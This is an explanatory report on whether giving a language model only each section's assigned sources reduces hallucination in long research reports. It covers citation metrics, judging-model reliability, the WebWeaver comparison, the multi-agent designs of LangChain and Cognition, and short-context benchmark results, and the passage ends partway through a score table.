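# Limiting a language model's context to assigned evidence to reduce hallucination: the evidence and its limits

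## What restricting the context means and how unsupported claims are counted

Limiting a language model's context to assigned evidence means having it write each section of a long, sourced document with only a small, fixed set of sources in its context. A model generates text one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time, based on its context, which consists of the instructions, the source documents and the text it has written so far. The alternative is to put all the sources in the context at once. The theory is that a model with less material to mix up will make fewer unsupported claims and attribute fewer claims to the wrong source. This report examines whether the theory holds and what the document loses when the context is restricted.

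A model can write without any sources, using only what it learned in training, called parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops at some date, and a reader cannot check it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for documents that match a query and places them in the context, and the model writes from them. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, divides the longer version of this process into four stages: breaking the question into sub-goals, turning those into search queries, collecting web pages, and writing the report. Restriction applies at the writing stage, where it limits how much of the collected material the model gets at once. The collection itself can stay the same.

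### Unsupported claims and false claims

An unsupported claim is a statement that the given sources do not back up, whether or not it is true. For example, the sources on a bridge might give 1932 as its opening year but omit its cost. A writer that puts the opening in 1934 has made an unsupported claim, which is also false if the sources are right. A writer that adds the correct cost from parametric knowledge has made an unsupported claim that is true. If the sources have the year wrong, a writer that copies "1932" has made a supported claim that is false. Restricting the context might prevent the 1934 date or the unsourced cost, but it cannot prevent errors copied from the sources.

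The concern here is whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and most of the literature on machine-written reports makes the same distinction. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) proposed a scoring framework called ARGUE. They assume the documents are truthful, leave checking them to others, and count true information that no document attests as hallucination. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, prompts the judging model to decide separately whether the source originally cited supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The prompt forbids the judge to use extra sources to improve the first verdict. Without this separation, a model that recites correct facts from memory would look as if it had used its sources well.

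### Ways of feeding a writer

In whole-context writing, all the gathered sources go into the context and the model writes the document in one pass or several. In a single pass, the earlier sections stay in the context as the model writes. In several passes, they are available only if the system's builder puts them back in. The "augmented generation" task at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is similar but asks for short answers. According to Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, participants receive one fixed, ranked list of passages for an answer of at most 400 words. Answers that short have no sections to divide the passages among.

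A builder can instead run a search before each section, using the section's heading or question as the query, and give the model the best matches. This keeps the context small, but nobody decides its contents in advance, and the same source may turn up for several sections.

Restricted writing in the strict sense fixes the sources before writing begins. After the search, an outline lists the sources or extracts each section may use, and the writer receives only those. The research system WebWeaver works this way. Whether the sources come from a fresh search or a fixed list, the builder can choose to give the writer the earlier sections too. Leaving them out lets the system write all the sections at the same time, but no section can take account of what another has already covered. If they are included, the context grows with every section and contains claims whose sources the current writer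 does not have.

Working systems blur these categories. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source research systems, each a chain of several models. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a main model called the orchestrator assembles the report. In MS-Agent, a separate "reporter" writes one chapter at a time and the orchestrator edits the result. Both depend heavily on notes and summaries that other models made from the source pages, a process Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. This complicates the idea of "the given sources", since a sentence may match the notes given to the writing model and still have no basis in any page, because the notes were wrong.

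### What changes when the context shrinks

Take an invented case: 100 sources of 1,000 tokens each, and a document of ten sections. Whole-context writing puts 100,000 tokens of sources before the writer every time. If an outline assigns ten sources to each section, the writer gets 10,000. (Earlier sections, if included, add the same amount in both cases. With sections of 1,000 tokens, the tenth has 109,000 tokens to work from in one arrangement and 19,000 in the other.)

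Cutting the context from 100 sources to ten shortens it and also changes three other things. The first is the number of distractors, which are texts that resemble the needed evidence but don't answer the question. If the section is about a drug's side effects in children, and twenty of the 100 sources report side effects in adults, those twenty are distractors. The full context includes all of them, while a competent outline might assign only one or two to the section. The second change is the position of the evidence. A passage in the fiftieth of 100 sources has 49,000 tokens of other sources before it and 50,000 after it. If the same source is fifth in a list of ten, those figures fall to 4,000 and 5,000. The third change is the number of possible wrong citations. For a claim that only one source supports, the model could cite any of 99 wrong sources in the full context, but only nine in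 the restricted one.

Restricting the context makes all four changes at once, so a better score for restricted writing is not enough to tell which change produced it. Separating them requires controls. An experimenter could pad the ten assigned sources with 90,000 tokens of unrelated filler to restore the length without the distractors. Moving the ten relevant sources to the front of the full hundred would mainly change their position. Keeping all hundred in the context but allowing citations to only ten would isolate the effect of the number of citable sources.

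Without such controls, it can be hard to tell what caused a result. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had two models research the same kind of question with between 2 and 150 tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions. As the number of calls rose, the share of cited statements that passed a fact check against the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links still worked and pages stayed on topic more than 92% of the time throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, which may be right. But more searching lengthens the input, adds distractors, shifts the evidence and multiplies the citable sources, and it also changes which sources the model finds and what it writes about. The experiment shows that cited pages can support far fewer of a model's statements even when the links work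 and the pages are relevant, but it did not test restricting what a model can draw on when it writes.

### Citation recall, precision and accuracy

The usual measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a citation. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

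Liu and colleagues also count a claim as supported when its citations support it only in combination. In their example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page that supports each half. The sentence counts as supported and both citations count as good. They combine recall and precision into a single figure using the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum and comes to about 67% in the ten-claim report. The TREC organisers instead give half credit for partial support. If one of the two failed citations in the ten-claim report supported part of its claim, weighted recall would be 65% and weighted precision about 81%.

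ARGUE, published a year later, defines recall and precision differently. Mayfield and colleagues use "nuggets", facts that a good report on the topic must contain, each written as a question with acceptable answers. Recall is the share of nuggets that the report covers with a proper citation. Precision is scored by sentence. A sentence loses credit if the cited document does not support it, or if it lacks a citation it should have had and makes its claim for the first time. In their worked example, a 16-sentence report about two films, eleven sentences are excluded from the count and the other five all earn credit, so precision is 100%. Recall is 60%, because the report covers three of the five required facts. This 60% reflects omitted facts, so it is not comparable to the 60% in the ten-claim report.

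Researchers also disagree over which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic". Mayfield and colleagues exempt introductions, background that repeats the request, and sentences that summarize others already cited. If the two uncited claims in the ten-claim report were summary sentences of this kind, exempting them would raise its recall from 60% to 75%. Recall figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same rule.

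A low citation recall does not necessarily mean the model invented things, either. Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2026 still call citation recall the standard measure, sort its failures into four kinds: statements with no basis in the writer's input, those that rely on uncited input, those that have lost their citation, and those whose citations are incomplete. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Only about 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Testing whether restricted writing reduces invention therefore requires comparing each claim with everything the writer was given, not only with what it cited.

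### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

Much of the later evidence uses the scores from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks set by specialists in 22 fields. It scores each report and its citations separately.

For the report score, RACE, a judging model rates comprehensiveness, depth, adherence to instructions and readability, using weights and criteria it writes for each task. It also rates a reference report, and the final score is the target's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, so a report rated equal to the reference gets 50 on a scale of 100. RACE does not test whether claims are supported, and the procedure removes citation formatting before judging, so a fluent report full of unsupported claims can score well.

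The citation score, FACT, measures support. A judging model extracts pairs, each made up of a statement and the web address cited for it, and drops repeats of the same fact from the same page. Software fetches each page, and the model decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that are supported, calculated for each task and then averaged over all tasks. A task with no pairs scores zero. In the ten-claim report, citation accuracy would be 75%, the same as precision.

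The accuracy calculation excludes uncited claims, so a report can score well with few citations. Deleting the two bad citations from the ten-claim report while keeping the claims raises accuracy to 100% but leaves recall at 60%. Deleting all but one good citation also gives 100% accuracy, but recall falls to 10%. Du and colleagues therefore also report "effective citations", the average number of supported statements per task, and their results show why both figures are necessary. By accuracy alone, GPT-4o with search did better than Gemini Deep Research, at 88.41% against 81.44%, but it averaged only 4.79 effective citations against Gemini's 111.21.

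### How a judging model decides, and where it errs

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time and had it judge whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. They suggested checking whether the sentence could follow the words "according to the citation". A judge must distinguish support from mere relevance. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook is on topic, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the citation fails.

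GPT-4o and the NIST assessors chose the same label for 56% of the pairs when the humans worked from scratch. When they disagreed, GPT-4o was more often the lenient one. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, treated near-synonyms (such as police and security specialists) as equivalent, or chose partial support because the theme was similar. The humans missed statements in the middle of a passage and occasionally seem to have relied on what they already knew. Another person re-judged 537 pairs, mostly drawn from these disagreements, and agreed with the model more often than with the first human, so some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

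Later judges are better, but still not dependable on individual claims. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on deliberately misleading citations and found that their judgments of support agreed only moderately to substantially with human-reviewed labels. Models with similar overall scores differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones. Hirsch and colleagues' method matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Judging models are much more reliable when scores are averaged. In both the 2024 and 2025 TREC evaluations, a judging model ranked whole systems much as the human assessors did, but its scores on single topics agreed less closely with theirs.

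Du and colleagues checked their judge on 100 pairs, and it agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" ones. With those error rates, true accuracies of 90% and 75% would be measured as about 87% and 74%. The judge is therefore mostly adequate for comparing two ways of writing, since the gap narrows slightly but the order stays the same.

Problems arise when the judge treats the two kinds of text differently. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that FACT assumes the cited page can still be fetched, so the judge may not have the evidence. FACT also judges each statement against one page at a time. The sentence about cycling, which combines sources and is fully supported under the rule of Liu and colleagues, could therefore fail twice unless the extraction step split it in two. A writer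 with all the sources in its context may well produce more sentences of that kind, and would then lose marks for combining sources.

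## The case for giving each section only its own sources

The main argument for restricted writing is that each section of a long document needs only a small part of the collected material, and the rest competes for the model's attention. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) make and test this argument in *WebWeaver*, which describes a research and writing system of the same name that they built at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. They say that a writer with all the evidence in its context overlooks details, partly because of the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models use evidence in the middle of a long input less well than evidence at its start or end. They also say that such a writer lets material for one section influence another, which they call "contextual bleeding".

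Suppose a report on Parkinson's disease has one section on early symptoms and another on the advanced disease. According to one source, up to half of patients in the last two stages have hallucinations or delusions. If that source is in the context while the model writes about early symptoms, the model may apply the figure to the wrong patients. A model that has only the sources on early symptoms cannot make this mistake. Li and colleagues compare this approach to a person writing a chapter from the notes for that chapter.

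To support the claim that leakage between sections is common, Li and colleagues cite *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025). That paper is about detecting content in a response that the context contradicts or does not support, and its test data are summaries of long texts with planted errors. This is a different problem from leakage between sections, so the claim is plausible but has little evidence behind it apart from WebWeaver's own results. *ViDR* (2026), a later system that also limits each section to the evidence cited in its part of the outline, adds the practical reason that such a section is easier to audit, since a checker has ten sources to go through instead of a hundred.

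### How WebWeaver works

WebWeaver consists of a planner and a writer. Each is a language model that reasons about what to do, takes an action, gets the result and reasons again.

The planner can search, write an outline or stop. When it searches, it sends several queries to Google at once and gets up to ten results for each. A second model picks the relevant results from their titles and snippets. For each page it picks, this model writes a short summary for the planner and extracts quotations and data, which go into a store that Li and colleagues call the memory bank. Each item in the store has a number. The planner works from the summaries, so it doesn't need the full evidence in its context. After some searching, it writes an outline and tags each part with the numbers of the relevant items. It then looks for gaps, searches again and revises the outline until it judges it complete.

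The writer starts with the finished outline. For each section, it fetches the items the outline lists by number, reasons about them and the sections it has already written, and then writes. Once the section is done, the software replaces the fetched items in the context with a one-line placeholder. The outline and the earlier sections stay.

On DeepResearch Bench, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as planner and writer, the system averaged about 16 search steps and 112 saved pages per task. The evidence came to about 67,000 tokens and the outline to nearly 4,900. The writer took about 25 steps to produce a report of 26,000 tokens, or close to 20,000 words.

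Li and colleagues print part of one run, on a question about the warning signs of Parkinson's disease and life after deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. The outline's entry on the Hoehn and Yahr scale, which divides the disease into stages, lists ten evidence numbers. The writer fetches those ten and writes the passage, attaching item numbers to most of its factual statements, so up to this point the run follows restricted writing as described.

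The same run shows how loose the restriction can be. Before the passage on the scale, the writer summarizes the whole report, including emergencies and care after surgery, although it has fetched only sources on the stages of the disease. It probably took those points from the outline, which lists them. A little later, it writes about early motor symptoms after fetching four items, none of which is among the five that the outline assigns to that part. (It had fetched one of the five for an earlier passage, but the software had since deleted it, as designed.) It cites one of the four and leaves much of the passage uncited. The outline guides the writer, but the writer chooses what to fetch. Some later systems are stricter. In *VeriTrace* (2026), the software filters out everything except the section's own quotations before the writer starts.

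### The comparison with a writer given everything

To test the restriction, Li and colleagues built a second writer that had the entire memory bank in its context and wrote the report in several steps. They call this "brute-force" writing and modelled it on LongWriter, an earlier method for generating very long texts. Both writers used Claude Sonnet 4.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) revised the restricted writer's scores when they published *WebWeaver* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The revised scores are means over three runs.

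| Measure | Whole evidence store | Restricted, 2025 version | Restricted, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (%) | 86.73 | 93.37 | 92.13 |
| Support | 90.95 | 98.73 | 98.69 |
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 | 49.47 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 | 49.72 |

The support score comes from DeepResearchGym, a benchmark of 100 real user queries, and the other three scores come from DeepResearch Bench. The share of citations that failed the check fell from 13.3% to 6.6% in the first version, a reduction of about half, and to 7.9% in the published version, a reduction of about two fifths. The restricted writer's citation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, so its variation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than five points. The other writer's scores are the same in both versions and have no reported standard deviation, so its variation is unknown.

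The gains in insight and readability are larger than they look, because a score of 50 means a tie with the reference report. Insight rose from 42.72 to 49.47, which is from about 75% of the reference's rating to about 98%. Readability rose from roughly 78% of the reference's rating to 99%. Comprehensiveness rose less, from a score of 48.12 to 51.65, and adherence to instructions hardly rose at all, from 49.23 to 50.57. Li and colleagues conclude that a model writing with less in its context reasons more deeply about that material.

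All the evidence fitted into Claude Sonnet 4's context window, the maximum input the model accepts, so missing material does not explain why the second writer did worse. This also weakens another claim of Li and colleagues, that the volume of evidence makes targeted retrieval necessary. The evidence had also already been selected. The store held 67,000 tokens from 112 pages, or about 600 tokens per page, all extracted because it seemed relevant. The restriction therefore helped even though the second writer was working from selected extracts rather than raw web pages.

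### How much weight the comparison can bear

The comparison covers a single writing model, which dates from May 2025. Li and colleagues ran WebWeaver with three other models but did not repeat the brute-force test on them. Within WebWeaver, the choice of model mattered far more than the restriction did. In the published figures, citation accuracy was 75.72% with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 67.03% with OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than either of them with the whole evidence store in its context. (The swap changed the planner as well as the writer, so it is not a pure test of writing.)

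The published version adds a comparison, on Qwen3-235B, between WebWeaver and a system that used the same search tools but kept everything in one running loop. WebWeaver scored 96.70 against 62.32 for support, and 50.80 against 46.16 for overall report quality. The advantage of the whole design is therefore not specific to Claude. However, the simpler system also lacked the separate planner and the evolving outline, so the gap cannot be attributed to restricting each section's sources.

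Even in the main test, the two writers may have differed in more than their sources. Li and colleagues designed both and had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully. The restricted writer reasons about the evidence before each section, and if the other did so less thoroughly, some of the gain in insight would come from the extra reasoning. The difference in context was also smaller than one might expect. Li and colleagues plot the average input at each writing step on an axis from 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, with the restricted writer always below the other. If the axis covers both curves, the restriction shortened the context by less than a factor of three. The outline and earlier sections presumably made up much of the restricted writer's input.

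The restricted writer's final reports were also substantially longer, and from the sixth step on it had produced more text in total than the brute-force writer. A longer report has more room for analysis, which a judge may reward. It can also contain as many failed citations as a shorter report, even at a lower failure rate. In the published version, the restricted reports averaged 217 supported citations at 92.13% accuracy, which implies about 236 citations and 19 failures per report. At the brute-force writer's failure rate, a report with 140 citations would also contain about 19 failures. Li and colleagues do not give the brute-force writer's citation count, so a reader of the restricted report may have met just as many bad citations, spread over more text.

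Models did all the grading in this comparison. Human ratings partly support the use of models to score insight and readability. Du and colleagues had more than 70 annotators with relevant degrees rate reports from four research systems on 50 Chinese tasks, and found a strong linear relation between their judge's scores and the human ones. But those reports came from different products, which are easier to tell apart than two ways of writing from the same evidence. The support score is less of a fact check than its name suggests. When Li and colleagues had a model rate outlines for support, they told it to require traceable, credible sources and to give a zero if there were no source addresses. A rating of that kind measures how well a text documents its claims, and a judge can give it without opening the cited pages.

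Citation accuracy does take the cited pages into account, but restriction is supposed to prevent an error that is hard for models to judge. A writer with too many sources will often cite one that is on the right subject but gives a different fact. Leung and colleagues found that such sources, on topic but factually wrong, were the most common reason their judges disagreed about whether a source was relevant. The judge in DeepResearch Bench decides only whether a source supports the claim, which is a clearer question, but it still has to detect the mismatch.

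The most serious gap is that citation accuracy doesn't measure uncited claims. In the Parkinson's report, for example, the writer states that loss of the sense of smell occurs in approximately 90% of patients, often years before motor symptoms. The citation covers only the words "Loss of sense of smell (anosmia)", so a judge that follows the citation marks would approve the symptom and never check the 90%. That figure may come from the fetched page, another source or parametric knowledge. Several paragraphs on tremor, slowness and rigidity in the same section have no citation.

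*ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark based on academic surveys, looks for such claims. It first extracts every statement that has a citation, then has the model list the remaining statements that assert specific, checkable facts, leaving out opinions and common knowledge. Li and colleagues did not run a similar check on their two writers. If restriction makes a writer cite what it has and fill the gaps from memory, citation accuracy would rise while the number of unsupported claims stayed the same or grew.

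Li and colleagues' other checks do not settle whether the writer should see only each section's own sources. Three doctoral students compared 15 WebWeaver reports with reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, without knowing which was which, and preferred WebWeaver's support in 76% of the judgments. But neither system was the brute-force writer. Li and colleagues also replaced the model that summarizes pages and extracts evidence with a much smaller one. The overall scores barely changed, which they take to confirm that most of the gain comes from the system's architecture. This shows that the smaller model extracts evidence well enough, but it doesn't test how the writer should receive that evidence.

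The comparison is decent evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 cited more accurately when it fetched its sources section by section, but weaker evidence that it made up less information.

### The same framework with a small model

WebWeaver's results with Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than the others, show that restricting context is not enough by itself. The model used the same tagged outlines and the same deletion of used evidence, but its citation accuracy was only about 25%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble with following instructions and calling tools reliably over many turns. Restricting the context helps little if the model fetches the wrong evidence or attaches the wrong citation number to a sentence.

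Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, which means they trained the existing model further on examples of a specific task. To get the examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 run WebWeaver on questions from online forums and communities, and kept only the runs that completed the whole process in the required format. This left about 3,300 examples of planning and 3,100 of writing. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B reached a citation accuracy of 85.9%.

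This change is far larger than the one between restricted and brute-force writing, and the restriction was in place throughout. The training covered planning as well as writing, so better outlines may account for part of the change. The fine-tuned model with restricted evidence still scored slightly below the 86.73% that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved with everything in its context. Training or replacing a weak model may therefore help more than restricting its sources.

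Citation accuracy more than tripled, while the report-quality score rose only from 45.78 to 48.11. Someone judging by report quality alone would hardly have noticed that most of the original model's citations were bad.

### Short contexts on other tasks

More recent support comes from Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*. To find out whether strong models ever need long inputs, they tested Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, seven of which involve questions about long texts. In the baseline, the model had the full text in its context. In the alternative, the text was stored in files, and the model used search commands to find relevant words and read short passages around them, at most 8,000 characters at a time. If the context still reached a set threshold, the model summarized its progress and continued in a fresh context with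 the task and that summary, a procedure called compaction. The tightest setting on the long texts capped the context at about 16,000 tokens.

Two of the benchmarks resemble research for a report. LOONG has 1,600 questions, each of which typically requires evidence from several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. With the full text, Opus 4.5 answered 38.9% of them perfectly and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%. With selective reading, they answered about 53% and 52% perfectly at all three context limits tested. AA-LCR has 100 questions that require reasoning across documents, with about 100,000 tokens of text per question. Opus 4.5's score rose from 65% to 84% under the tightest limit, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 82% to 83%. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions, the differences were negligible, with Opus 4.5 losing 0.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gaining 1.8.

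The gains were largest on tests such as RULER, which hide specific facts in long texts. On RULER, Opus 4.5 found on average 62.5% of the required answers with the full text and 95.7% with selective reading, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 65.5% to 96.4%. These figures overstate the case for selective reading in writing tasks. RULER's inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, too long for Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000, so the model could not read the whole text at once in the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is large enough, but a command that searches a file for a word is naturally good at finding hidden facts. Belcak and colleagues suggest this about the simplest of these tests, where both models reached 100%.

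On the multi-document questions, the models also wrote far more with selective reading than in the baseline, which complicates the comparison. In the LOONG baseline, the models produced about 300,000 and 100,000 tokens in total, or fewer than 200 per question. With selective reading, they produced between 3,000 and 9,000 per question, including search commands and reasoning. AA-LCR shows a similar imbalance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working through the problem in steps, which a model could also do with the full text in its context. On LongBench v2, Opus 4.5 wrote about the same amount either way and gained nothing from selective reading. This is only a hint, because the benchmarks differ in other respects too, but a fair test would have allowed the same amount of reasoning in both arrangements.

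Short contexts were also usually cheaper. At list prices, running Opus 4.5 on LOONG cost $1,367.50 with the full texts and about $500 with selective reading, but the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on LongBench v2 rose from about $79 to $90. Belcak and colleagues estimate much larger savings, up to 233-fold on one benchmark, on the assumption that providers would charge less for models with shorter context windows.

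The tasks end in a short answer, a choice or a number rather than a report, and the score depends on whether that answer is right. A wrong answer might be an invention, an oversight or a reasoning error, and the experiment didn't count unsupported claims. The model also chose what to read and could search all the documents again if a passage raised a new question, whereas a writer with assigned evidence depends on whoever chose that evidence. The experiment therefore supports keeping the context small more than it supports choosing its contents in advance. WebWeaver falls between these approaches, since its writer has an assigned list but can fetch any item in the store.

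Another benchmark, FRAMES, has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The model had to search both with compaction, which discards evidence along the way, and without it, keeping everything it found. Compaction made the results worse at every setting, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Opus 4.5 and 1.5 to 3.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses are small, but the task resembles writing a section that has to connect findings from several others.

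Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction loses information, as when a model tosses a coin repeatedly and later has to recall one particular toss. They therefore keep the complete record outside the context, where the model can look things up. They also state that their results do not rule out tasks for which a long context is better. As with WebWeaver, how well the method works depends on the model. When they limited the context to 16,000 tokens on a set of programming tasks, the share solved by the smaller Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because the model wrote so much as it worked that it had too little room to make progress between summaries.

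## The case for one writer who sees all the sources

The strongest argument for whole-context writing is that some claims depend on several sources at once. A writer can make such claims, or notice that they are wrong, only if it has those sources together. If the outline puts two related sources in different sections, neither section's writer can compare them, however carefully it cites.

### Claims that need several sources

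Suppose a document covers the effects of a dam. The section on fish uses an ecological survey, which found that the dam cut the river's flow by 40%. The section on farming uses a report from the dam's operator, which puts the cut at 15%. Each section cites its figure correctly, so citation recall, precision and accuracy are all 100%. But the document gives two incompatible figures, several pages apart, without mentioning that its sources disagree. A writer with both sources could have pointed this out and might have found the reason, for instance that the survey measured the flow in summer and the operator averaged it over the year.

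The problem is harder to spot if the fish section leaves out its figure, because the reader then sees only the operator's 15% and doesn't learn that anyone disputes it.

Comparisons, totals and trends also need several sources. To compare this dam with another, a writer needs figures that cover the same things for both. To add up the costs, it needs every source that reports part of them, and it must check that no payment is counted twice. A writer who sees fish catches only for 2010 and 2020 may report a steady decline, even though a source assigned to another section shows that the catch had collapsed by 2015 and then partly recovered. Negative claims need the most sources, because a writer has to read all of them before it can say that none measured the flow before construction.

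Unexpected links between sources are the hardest to plan for. One source might mention that the dam traps silt, while another, assigned to the section on tourism, mentions that a beach at the river's mouth is shrinking. Unless the planner spots the connection, no section will say that the dam may be causing the beach to shrink.

A set of 100 sources contains 4,950 pairs. If ten sections each get ten different sources, only 450 of those pairs, or 9%, appear in the same context. A competent outline groups related sources, so it will bring together far more than 9% of the pairs that matter, but it can only group sources whose relation the planner has identified. WebWeaver's planner works from short summaries, and a summary of the ecological survey might well omit the flow figure.

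An outline that changes during the research can recover some of these links. VeriTrace organizes its research as a graph of concepts, which it can restructure when the evidence doesn't fit. *VeriTrace* reports that removing most of this ability lowered report quality by 4.61 points on nine tasks where the full system had restructured its graph in at least two of three runs, but by only 0.92 points on tasks where it had never done so. Nine tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that a poor first plan lowers report quality and that a system can correct it before the writing starts.

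### LangChain's move to a single writer

*Open Deep Research* (2025) is a freely available research system from LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. Martin (2025), who built it, gave up on separately written sections after two failed attempts. In the version from late 2024, one model listed the sections, other models researched and wrote them in parallel, and the software joined the results. The reports were sometimes disjointed, so Martin let the models plan their research more flexibly. Each model still wrote its own section in parallel, and the reports were still disjointed. Martin finally moved all the writing to a step after the research.

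In the resulting system, a supervising model divides the question into sub-topics and gives each to a sub-agent, a model with its own context. The sub-agent searches, then writes up its findings with citations, leaving out irrelevant pages and failed searches. One model then writes the whole report in a single pass from all these write-ups. For a request to compare two products, LangChain recommends researching each product separately and then combining the results, so the model that writes the comparison has the findings on both products.

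This is a developer's experience rather than an experiment. Neither account compares scores for the three versions, and the models and search methods were changing at the same time. Both failed versions wrote their sections in parallel, so no writer could read what the others had written. LangChain doesn't report trying to write the sections in order, each from its own sources but with the earlier sections in the context. The disjoint reports are therefore evidence against parallel writing, and only indirectly against restricting each section's sources.

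The final system's writer works from the sub-agents' write-ups, not from the pages, so the system is not a pure case of whole-context writing either. In the dam example, the writer could notice the disagreement only if both write-ups included the flow figure. LangChain kept the research contexts separate because, in its tests, a single agent that researched several sub-topics gave worse answers and ran fewer searches on each topic before stopping. LangChain attributes this to having many search results on different topics in one context. Li and colleagues make much the same argument for restricted writing.

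### Cognition's argument about unstated decisions

Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin. His June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* offers an explanation for the problem Martin met. *Context Engineering* (2025), a commentary on the essay, quotes its two principles. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work and not only messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that these decisions cause bad results when they conflict.

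In Yan's example, retold in the interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), two agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One builds the background and the other builds the bird. The first might produce a background that looks like Super Mario, and the second a bird that belongs in a different game. Both followed their instructions, but the main agent never specified a common style. Giving both agents the full context helps, but if they work at the same time, neither has access to the decisions the other is making.

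Writers of separate sections make similar decisions. In the report on the dam, one writer might count everything below the dam as "downstream" and another only the first fifty kilometres. One might measure change from the year construction began and another from the year the reservoir filled. An outline rarely settles such details. The conflicts can go unnoticed because a report with incompatible definitions may still read perfectly well, whereas incompatible code often fails when it runs.

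Yan recommends having agents work one after another, each knowing what the previous one did. WebWeaver's writer already works this way, since it writes the sections in order and keeps the earlier ones in its context. Yan's argument is therefore much stronger against parallel writing than against restricted writing in general. It still counts against WebWeaver's practice of deleting the sources behind earlier sections. Yan wants later agents to have the files that earlier ones examined as well as their output, and a finished section doesn't show which figures its writer rejected. But Yan accepts that the full record of a long task eventually outgrows the context window, and Cognition trained a separate model to condense it.

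Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* similarly recommends starting with a single agent and describes teams whose elaborate systems lost context at each handoff.

Cognition (2026) partly changed its position in April 2026, when it announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for certain tasks. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes Yan's follow-up essay, which recommends that only one agent write at a time while others contribute advice or criticism. Devin's code reviewer, for example, deliberately starts without the context of the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Cognition thinks the reviewer does well partly because its context is short. That may be right, but the summary gives no figures for a reviewer with the full context, so the bug count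 shows only that the review is useful.

Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large projects among other agents, but the company has not worked out how one agent should report a discovery that ought to change what the others are doing. A section writer who comes across the 40% figure would have the same problem. Cognition now uses one writer for consistency and a short, separate context for checking.

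### Counting across a long document with small contexts

Adding up facts scattered through a long text should favour a model that sees the whole text, if any task does. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, October 2026) tested this on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark that strings many short items together and asks questions about them as a whole, such as how many belong to a certain category. The paper compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received the entire document, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model that Sandlund had fine-tuned to work in contexts of at most 8,000 tokens.

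The small model has one tool that reads a chosen stretch of the document and another that starts a fresh copy of the model with instructions for part of the task. To count something, the model splits the document in half and gives each half to a copy, which splits it again until the pieces are small enough to read. The last copies count, and those above them add up the results. If the order of the text matters, each copy instead reads one stretch, updates a running result and passes it to the next copy.

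The scores below are out of 100. The last column shows the scores of the same small model without the fine-tuning, reading the whole document. Sandlund could run it only up to 40,000 tokens.

| Document length (tokens) | GPT-5.4, whole document | Fine-tuned Qwen, 8,000-token contexts | Original Qwen, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 53.6 |
| 20,000 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
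| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 38.8 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 | – |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 | – |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 | – |

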